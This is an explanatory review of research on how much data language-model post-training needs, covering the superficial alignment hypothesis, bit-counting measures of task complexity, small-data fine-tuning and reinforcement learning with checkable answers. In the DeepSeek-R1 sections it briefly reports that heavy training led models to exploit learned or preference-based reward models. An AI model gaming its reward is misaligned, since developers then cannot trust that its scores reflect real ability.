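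Newer work finds similar curves in other settings. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trains a model to use information from documents, with examples generated by a program without human annotators. The model's score rose from 13.7 with no training to 16.0 after 100 examples, 20.2 after 1,000 and 22.8 after 9,625. About 70% of the improvement came from the first 1,000 examples, but the score was still rising at the end. In *SWE-Master* (2026), training on 60,000 examples raised the share of software problems an agent could fix from 6.2% to 57.8%, and the gains began to level off only after 48,000. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports steady gains from 10,000 to 50,000 selected instructions for models of three sizes.

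These results don't give a general rule for how many examples a task needs. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on code, maths and general data. Some kinds of data helped with the same tasks in every base model, while the effects of others varied substantially between models.

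### Could the extra data still be bringing out old abilities?

A model's maths score can rise after fine-tuning even if it learned no new maths. The base model may already have been able to solve a problem one time in twenty, and training may only have made the correct solution more common.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best empirical evidence for this in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 7,500 examples and sampled 256 answers to each GSM8K problem. A single answer was right 49.5% of the time, but 97.7% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 256. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 7.9% and 72.0%.

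They then increased the training data to as many as 960,000 examples for GSM8K, and single-attempt accuracy rose to 82.6%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed. In their view, the extra examples made the model more reliable without extending what it could do.

Small improvements in reliability add up over a long solution, because every step has to be right. Li and colleagues put the chance of getting a step right at 78.9% after 7,500 examples and 94.2% after 960,000. If every step has the same chance, the chance of getting a four-step problem right rises from 39% to 79%.

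However, 256 attempts is a generous test. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, and because only the final number is checked, some of those successes may be bad solutions that happened to reach the right answer. The set-up is also somewhat circular, because Li and colleagues justified testing a fine-tuned model on the grounds that fine-tuning doesn't add capabilities, which is the point in dispute.

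Results for an untuned model avoid that problem. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the pretrained Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% on GSM8K, and about 60% with 16 solved problems in the prompt. Raghavendra's team used this model or a close relative, but their curve starts far lower, at 36% after 100 training examples, and takes thousands more to reach 60%. The team tested its models with no examples in the prompt, so much of the improvement may come from the model learning to do without examples what it could already do with them. The LIMA-trained model scored only 14.7%, probably because LIMA's data failed to bring out maths ability that the model already had.

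In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and then finds most of its speed by adjusting everything around them. He accepts from Raghavendra's results that post-training can teach new skills, but writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it was already in the pretraining data. He rejects the word "superficial", because what post-training brings out can change a model's behaviour and scores enormously. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) also defends the hypothesis, on the grounds that a model may need very little added information to perform strongly, even if reaching the best possible performance may take a great deal.

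Qi's team controlled the pretraining of its models, so it could test how well fine-tuning makes up for gaps in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 100,000 maths examples proved a poor substitute for pretraining on maths. A model pretrained on general web text scored 6% on a corrected version of GSM8K after this fine-tuning. Another copy, which was first trained on 50 billion more tokens, mostly about maths, scored 21% after the same fine-tuning.

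For a developer who needs correct answers, bringing out an ability can be as much work as teaching one. Li's model needed 960,000 examples to become reliable at school maths. But GPT-4 Turbo generated them from the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set, about 128 for each original, so people didn't have to write them. In a comparison at 7,500 examples, training on GPT-4 Turbo's questions worked almost as well as training on human-written ones (49.5% versus 50.2%).

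## Can the superficial alignment hypothesis be stated precisely enough to test?

Llama-2-7B learned almost nothing from Li's 960,000 examples if having a capability means sometimes producing the right answer, but it learned a great deal if that means getting the answer right on the first try. Supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree.

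The hypothesis as Zhou's team worded it doesn't settle this, because it leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* calls the wording a bit vague and argues against the corollary about small datasets instead. Raghavendra's team and Lambert took the hypothesis to mean that scores should level off after a few examples. In Interconnects, Lambert also compares it to the belief that post-training is "just for vibes". He is objecting to the claim that post-training changes little, whereas supporters usually mean that it takes little to make the change.

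Supporters also measure "how little" in different units. LIMA used 1,000 training examples, other researchers changed as few as 13 of a model's parameters, and URIAL changed none, using a three-example prompt instead. It isn't obvious how these amounts compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose converting all of them into bits.

### The shortest program that does the job

They define a task by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability p for each input, and a scoring rule S. In school maths, the inputs are word problems. For "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", S gives 1 to the answer "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. A program P then has an average score:

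score(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x drawn from p

The complexity of a task T is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P) ≥ δ

A program that answers "five" to every problem is tiny and nearly always wrong. A slightly longer one could add up the numbers in the question, which works for the fruit problem but fails if somebody eats an orange, because the program would then need to subtract. To get 90% of problems right, a program has to interpret ordinary English and plan several steps of arithmetic, and nobody knows how to write a short program that does this. Storing the answers doesn't help, because the number of possible problems is unlimited.

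Now suppose the program can use a language model's weights, θ, without their counting towards its length. It may only have to pass the problem to the model and indicate what kind of answer to give. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), and the saving is the information the model contains about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

As an invented example, if scoring 90% on school maths takes a billion bits without the model and 10,000 bits with it, the model contains 999,990,000 bits of information about school maths at that score.

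The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program to reach a high score without a pretrained model, but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as a short program or a high score, so they plot score against program length and set no cut-off. This is reasonable, but it makes superficiality a matter of degree. They also can't measure how long the programs would have to be without a model, so they assume that their tasks would need long ones.

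The new version omits the old one's claim about format. A few hundred bits are enough to write down that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. A program containing that sentence gives an older model a new fact, but under the definition it counts the same as any other short program. So we can't conclude from a small number of bits that post-training mainly teaches style.

### Turning examples, adapters and prompts into programs

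In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any data it needs. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length, though the script does. The three kinds of support become three kinds of program:

- **Examples.** The program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The program contains the finished adapter, usually at 16 bits per weight. The standard type is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.
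- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it puts before each question.

The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token that the model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

Any program that works sets an upper limit on the complexity, because the shortest program can't be longer than one already found. It may be much shorter, and no general procedure can find it. So a short program with a high score supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't refute it.

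### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For most experiments, they used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining adds millions of instruction examples. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM8K school maths problems.

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
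|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, school maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |

Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 without help on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, all three models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

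The shortest programs have little room for examples because much of their length is code. The script takes 3,704 bits in a prompting program and 2,832 in one that trains on examples. Whichever type reached 72.2% had at most about 1,500 bits (less than 200 bytes) left for its examples.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a subset of examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters produced the longest programs. LIMA and URIAL are both ways of finding short programs, and each works best at a different length, so they needn't be rival explanations.

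These results also partly reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra's rising curves. The 151-kilobyte program is 277 times as long as the 545-byte one but scores only six points higher. Much larger programs did not substantially improve on that score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suspect that solving the remaining problems may take considerably more information.

Counting bits can also make a supposedly small change look large. BitDelta, an earlier method, stores the changes from fine-tuning in about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that is 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the maths training set.

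### What post-training does to the length

The programs that got the most out of the pretrained models were much longer.

| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | School maths | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Checkable instructions | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B | School maths | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

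SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its 6.2-gigabyte "program" is essentially a complete retrained copy of the model. A program that long gives no reason to call the change superficial. Pretraining still mattered a great deal, since an Olmo 3 7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on maths.

For the official post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved scores little. Scores were also higher, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on maths. In the hypothesis's terms, pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it.

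That kilobyte is a poor guide to how much data the performance required, however, because the measure doesn't count what post-training has already stored in the weights. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or roughly 150 gigabytes, and Olmo 3's used 45 billion. Both datasets included material based on the training data for these same tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the effect.

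### How much can the last layer do?

A rival definition stays closer to LIMA's idea of style. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count as superficial whatever a model can gain by changing only its final choice of words. A language model's main layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and an output matrix, W, converts h into a score for every possible next token. The team froze the main layers of Llama-2 and added an adjustment to the output matrix:

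scores = (W + ΔW) × h

ΔW was trained to match the official chat version's token probabilities as closely as possible. The layers that combine information from different parts of the text did not change, so any improvement had to come from choosing different tokens from the same internal calculations.

| Test and model size | Base model | Output layer adjusted | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
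| School maths, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better), 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On average, adjusting the output layer gave 58% of the chat model's improvement in maths and all of its improvement in toxicity. It also worked better for maths than training on LIMA's data, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to only 5.8%. The first ten or so tokens of the chat model's answers were the easiest to reproduce, which fits the finding by Lin's team that tuning changes the start of an answer most.

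In one problem, Toula buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it set out the steps methodically, as the chat model does, which helped it find the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but it then gave the total as $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining error to a lack of the deeper ability to integrate context.

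The result depends on treating the last layer as the superficial one, which is debatable, since a change can be tiny and still affect every layer of the model. Llama-2-7B's output matrix has about 131 million entries, so ΔW would take up 260 megabytes if stored in full. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same kind of adjustment on Olmo 3 7B, and the resulting programs were neither short nor especially accurate. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single matrix can extract.

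### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of that sort. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, lets the model's matrices move only in a few directions fixed in advance, partly at random. Training sets only how far they move in each direction, and many matrices can share the same settings. With 13 settings at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

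Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

The 15-point gain may be overstated, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. From that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than four points. The evidence from harder problems is stronger. Training 13 parameters raised the average across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%.

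The model had already been instruction tuned, so the result doesn't show what training 26 bytes can do for a base model. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only maths, and suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

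*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) starts from models that have only been pretrained, and its results are less extreme. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

Even the size of an adapter can overstate how much information it needs. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed finished adapters until they kept only 90% of the benefit of training. Keeping that much took 0.41 bits per adapter weight for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same maths data. The number of bits a model learns from a dataset therefore depends on the model.

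In their oddest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions paired with the right final answers but reasoning from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Drastically compressing the adapter then raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before the training. The training had evidently produced something useful along with the damage, and the useful part took much less space to store.

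### From bits to labels

Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that these measurements count only the length of the final program, which leaves out the work of finding it. They trained every maths adapter, however small, on all 395,000 examples in their dataset. For the instruction-following adapters, they had a post-trained Olmo 3 model attempt about 15,000 prompts ten times each, and kept 37,000 distinct answers that passed an automatic check.

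The contrast is sharper for the 13-parameter update. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it took 90,000 right-or-wrong marks to find 208 bits. The team also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which would bring the total to about 1.9 million marks for one size of update.

A four-digit PIN has the same property. It takes about 13 bits to write down, but someone who learns only whether each guess is right may need 10,000 guesses. If the lock also indicated whether the guess was too high or too low, 14 guesses would always be enough. The number of labels needed depends on how much each one reveals as well as on the length of the answer.

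A right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit of information on average, and so does a preference comparison. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a similar rule of thumb for reinforcement learning, about one bit per attempt. A demonstration contains far more, but much of it is incidental, such as whether the solution begins with "First" or "To start". Morris and colleagues think this is why imitation worked badly with 13 parameters. Because nothing in a demonstration marks which features matter, imitation trains the model to reproduce them all, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

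One demonstration can still be enough when the model already has a short list of possibilities. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?" A model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what it takes the task to be. A single example can show which reply is wanted without teaching the model any arithmetic.

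Donoway's team, which includes Jan Leike, proposes measuring what a model learns from its training data instead of the length of a finished program. Their excess description length is:

EDL = bits needed to encode the n training answers while the model learns − n × bits per new answer afterwards

If the model encodes 100 answers in 1,000 bits as it learns, and new answers take 8 bits each by the end, the EDL is 200 bits. Memorising random answers gives an EDL of about zero, because it doesn't make new answers easier to predict. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from one example.

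Counting examples raises a different problem when a task has many separate parts. If the task involves 100 equally common concepts and the model has to see each at least once, random sampling takes 519 examples on average, though someone who knew the concepts could choose 100. Rare cases are also easy to miss in the results. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule for 1% of inputs contributes only 1% of its benefit to the average. Counting bits doesn't solve this coverage problem, because task complexity also uses an average score, and a short program can score 99% while failing on every instance of one uncommon type of request.

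There is a more favourable connection between bits and labels. If a program is short, a good score on a modest number of labelled examples is less likely to be luck, because there are fewer short programs that could have fitted them by chance. In a simple version of the mathematics, for programs of b bits and n independently drawn labels, there is a 95% chance that none of them has a true error rate exceeding its measured one by more than:

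margin = √[(b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n]

| Program | Bits | Labelled examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small adapter for a safety classifier | 80 | 792 | 19 points |
| The 13-parameter maths update | 208 | 7,500 | 10 points |
| Ordinary LoRA adapter for a safety classifier | 800,000 | 300,567 | 96 points |

The sizes in the two classifier rows come from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), which derives a tighter guarantee from the same principle. The adapted models judge whether another model's output is safe. The smallest adapters had a meaningful limit on their error rate even with 792 labels. Ordinary LoRA adapters had no useful guarantee even with 300,567 labels, although their measured error on that dataset was 2 to 7 points lower than the smallest adapters'.

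The guarantee holds however long the search took, but a longer search can require more human labour. In the maths experiment it didn't, because a program could produce all 90,000 marks from the same 7,500 reference answers. If someone had needed to read a new response for each mark, as with the preference comparisons for InstructGPT, finding those 26 bytes would have taken much more human work.

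## Does the small-data result hold for reasoning and agent tasks?

Training on LIMA's examples makes a model pleasant to talk to but does little for its maths. Three papers from 2025 applied the same approach to harder tasks. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 817 worked solutions to competition maths problems, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000, mostly in maths and science. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 78 examples to train an agent, a model that completes long tasks with software tools.

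All three models improved a great deal, and each roughly matched or beat the same model trained on a far larger set. But stronger language models wrote many of the solutions, so the results show that few examples can be enough, but not that people need to write little.

| | LIMO | s1 | LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GLM-4.5 |
| Examples | 817 | 1,000 | 78 |
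| Who wrote the solutions | People and several models | Google's Gemini | GPT-5, working with four PhD students |
| Test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | AgencyBench |
| Score before | 16.5% | 26.7% | 45.1% |
| Score after | 57.1% | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| Same model, larger set | 50.2% (114,000 examples) | 53.3% (59,000) | 47.8% (10,000) |

None of the three started from a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, and GLM-4.5's developers had built it for reasoning, coding and agent work. The counts in the table include only the examples added after that training.

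The examples are also long. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, including the prompt. The average is about 5,000 in s1's largest subject areas and 42,400 in LIMI, so LIMI's 78 examples contain more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000.

### Two maths models

AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The 2024 test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. LIMO and s1 report scores ten points apart for the model they both started from, probably because LIMO averaged 16 attempts per problem and s1 took one. The scores are now of historical interest only, since OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 83.8% when the s1 team updated its comparison in early 2025, and newer models have gone further.

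LIMO started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those that the best reasoning models of the time usually got right. The abstract reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is the model's score after training on 100,000 examples from another dataset, NuminaMath. Before that training, the model scored 16.5%, so the NuminaMath examples had made it worse.

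The comparison with OpenThoughts-114k, an open dataset of solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is more informative. Training on it raised the AIME score to 50.2%, about two problems short of LIMO. The gap was much wider on the average of ten tests, where the OpenThoughts model scored 58.3% and LIMO scored 72.8%. But training on OpenThoughts also lowered the score on primary-school maths from 56.7% to 39.0%. Such a large drop on easy problems, alongside a large gain on competition problems, may mean the model was failing to finish its answers or format them correctly, so I would be cautious about attributing its lower average to the number of examples.

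The s1 comparison is cleaner because the 1,000 examples are a subset of the 59,000. The model trained on the full pool took 394 GPU hours to train instead of 7 and solved one more AIME problem. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from more data.

The selection method used for s1 seems to have helped, unlike many of those that Diddee and Ippolito tested. Muennighoff's team kept questions that two Qwen models had both failed, spread them over 50 subjects and favoured those for which Gemini had written a long solution. A model trained on 1,000 random questions from the pool scored 36.7%, solving four fewer problems than the model trained on the chosen 1,000.

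The strongest evidence that these examples bring out existing ability is that an older model scored far lower after training on them. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same size and design as the newer model, on the same 817 solutions. It reached 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. The two differed mainly in that the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in maths and code.

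### The authors of the solutions

People wrote the questions for s1, but Gemini wrote everything the model learned to imitate. The pool includes 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics, which came with handwritten solutions, but the researchers generated new solutions with Gemini. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions used for training correct, and the team kept the rest because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

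A week after releasing s1, the team had DeepSeek-R1 solve the same 1,000 questions and trained a new version, s1.1, on its solutions. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The human contribution was the same in both versions, so the gain came entirely from better machine-written solutions.

LIMO is less clear-cut because its candidate solutions came from official answer sheets, human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. The researchers kept the solutions with correct answers, identified what the good ones shared (clear structure, fuller explanation at the hard steps, frequent checking), and then used rules and a language model to choose among them. Training on the best of five grades of solution gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. But in a side experiment, R1 wrote all the solutions to 500 problems from past AIME exams, and a model trained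 on those reached 51.5%. Most of LIMO's improvement therefore didn't require human-written solutions.

The amount of data needed also seems less settled when a model writes the training examples. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model the same size as s1.1 on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The s1 paper gives that model's AIME 2024 score as 72.6% in one place and 58.3% in another, so its lead over s1.1's 56.7% is either about 16 points or less than 2. Two open models, each trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3% and 43.3%. If a larger set of machine-written solutions helps, a developer can use it, since producing the extra examples mostly takes more computing.

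### Seventy-eight agent tasks

Each of LIMI's examples took more human work. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers. GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from real changes to popular software projects, and four PhD students checked the quality of its tasks. The students then worked through all 78 with GPT-5, giving feedback until each was finished. Each example records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the results and the students' comments.

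LIMI scored 73.5% on AgencyBench. In the main comparison, GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 examples of coding agents scored 47.8%, which is 25.7 points lower. The "53.7% improvement" in LIMI's abstract is the same gap expressed as a relative increase. Training on another set of 260 agent recordings lowered the score to 29.2%, well below that of GLM-4.5 without fine-tuning, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a good result either.

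AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and they resemble LIMI's training tasks far more than they do the data in the larger sets. The paper illustrates its demonstrations with a request to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku in five stages. Building a browser version of Gomoku is also one of the ten test tasks. If that example comes from the training data, AgencyBench partly measures what the model remembers from training.

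The effect was small on other benchmarks. Without the command-line tools, GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7% on seven measures of coding, scientific computing and customer service, and LIMI averaged 50.0%. With the tools, the individual scores average 42.1% before training and 45.6% after. LIMI therefore shows that 78 long examples can adapt a capable agent to a particular kind of work, but it is weak evidence that they make a better agent in general.

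### Checking answers instead of writing solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not need human-written solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer or produce code that passes the tests.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took this furthest with a model called R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, and used no demonstrations at all. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the program gave each a reward r for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each response with the others to the same question:

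advantage of a response = (its r − the average r) / the standard deviation of r

Suppose all 16 answers have the right layout, so only correctness varies, and 4 of them are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

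R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Nobody had shown it how to reason at length, but its responses grew longer and it began to stop and recheck its work. The published settings imply that training used about 208,000 different questions and 5.3 million attempts.

Those questions still needed reference answers or tests, but an answer key provides a lot of feedback for little human work. Unlike the judgements that Christiano worried about, it stays valid as the model changes. It can be used to mark any attempt by any model, including one that solves the problem in a way its author never thought of. An answer key is therefore as reusable as a demonstration, while also providing feedback on the model's own behaviour.

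The method works only where such a check exists. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because heavy training leads a model to exploit them. They also acknowledge that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. "No demonstrations" therefore describes only the post-training.

### Why R1 went back to examples

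R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model followed instructions poorly. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1, the version meant for users, in stages that alternated training on examples with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
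| Base model after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first few thousand examples did roughly what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The model trained on them followed instructions much better than R1-Zero and was more pleasant to use, but it was worse at competition maths. Reinforcement learning made up most of the difference in maths. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker maths to the small size of this first set.

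According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the set included reasoning by R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. People probably didn't write most of the set, but its exact composition is unknown.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples were the model's own reasoning. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and kept the correct ones. The other roughly 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and partly reused the data behind an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek then used 66,000 preference comparisons made by a model, where a developer might once have used 250,000.

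Guo and colleagues report that they still used human annotation to create examples for tasks whose results no program could check, and that they ran reinforcement learning on these tasks for only a few hundred steps. In the final stage, they used preference-based rewards for just the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with these rewards led the model to exploit them.

### One problem, nearly two million attempts

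If reinforcement learning mostly needs problems with known answers, it may not need many of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on a single problem can improve a model's reasoning by a surprising amount. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained heavily on maths.

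In one of their best problems, the model has to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The model could already do nearly all of this before training. It usually answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key listed 12.8.

Training on this problem alone raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 75.2%, and 7,500 gave 75.4%. The researchers report the score of whichever checkpoint did best on the test, which inflates all the results.

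The model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times in every training step, or about 1.9 million times by the best checkpoint, at step 1,860. By then its working on the sail problem had degenerated into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems were still perfectly readable.

Much of the gain had little to do with the sail problem. Before training, the model responded to one test equation by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues found that training it to vary its output more, without checking its answers, raised the score to 63.4%. Training with the answer key raised it to 74.8% in the same set of experiments, so the reward accounts for perhaps 11 points of the 39-point gain. Rewarding the wrong answer, 4, still left the model at 57.0%, far above its starting score.

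The effect was also much smaller in other models. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on 1,209 problems did no better. More problems helped a small Qwen model that had already learned to reason from R1's solutions. Its average over six maths tests was 44.3% after training on one problem, 46.8% after four and 47.9% after sixteen. Presumably it no longer made the simple presentation mistakes that training on any one problem can fix.

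### Eight wrong sums

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separated presentation from reasoning more deliberately in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on school maths solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. A program had inserted errors into the solutions, such as dividing instead of multiplying, and carried each error through to the end. The team varied the type and position of the error and the share of solutions affected, producing 361 versions of the training data.

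With correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of test problems before reinforcement learning. With errors in every solution, it averaged 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, the average was about 60% whatever the share of bad solutions. (A problem counts as solved here if either of two attempts is right.)

The researchers then replaced the solutions with three-line sums that had the right layout and nothing else. Some of the sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

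| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Thousands of correct maths solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.3% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that examples teach a model form, while the reasoning itself comes from reinforcement learning. They suggest that training on detailed solutions ties the model to one way of working, so it explores less. Qi and colleagues saw something similar in their own small models, which gained less from reinforcement learning if they had first trained on more examples or gone through them more times.

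The advantage of wrong sums over correct ones deserves little weight. It also appeared with 64 examples but not at other sizes, and training on sums like 655 + 115 = 26 should not improve arithmetic. The large gap between 35% and the other scores is more robust, but part of it reflects how the program marked answers. It accepted an answer only if it followed four hash signs, and the model without examples formatted its solutions badly. When the researchers allowed 32 attempts at each problem, that model solved 80.1%, and the others scored less than ten points higher.

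A program can generate the eight sums, so the human-written part of this experiment is the 7,473 training problems and their correct answers, all of which were used in reinforcement learning. The study covers only one small model and one easy type of problem, but in that setting, checking the answer mattered much more than the quality of the demonstrations.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

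Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already reach. Much of the argument depends on how many problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the score on a first attempt but leaves that number unchanged, the second explanation looks better. It also looked better when Li's team gave Llama-2 256 attempts at each problem after supervised training.

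Qi and colleagues provide some evidence for sharpening. They trained one of their 1-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning for up to 32 passes through 100,000 maths problems. Beyond four passes, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell considerably, but the share of correct attempts on the problems it could still solve kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more confident in answers it was already getting right.

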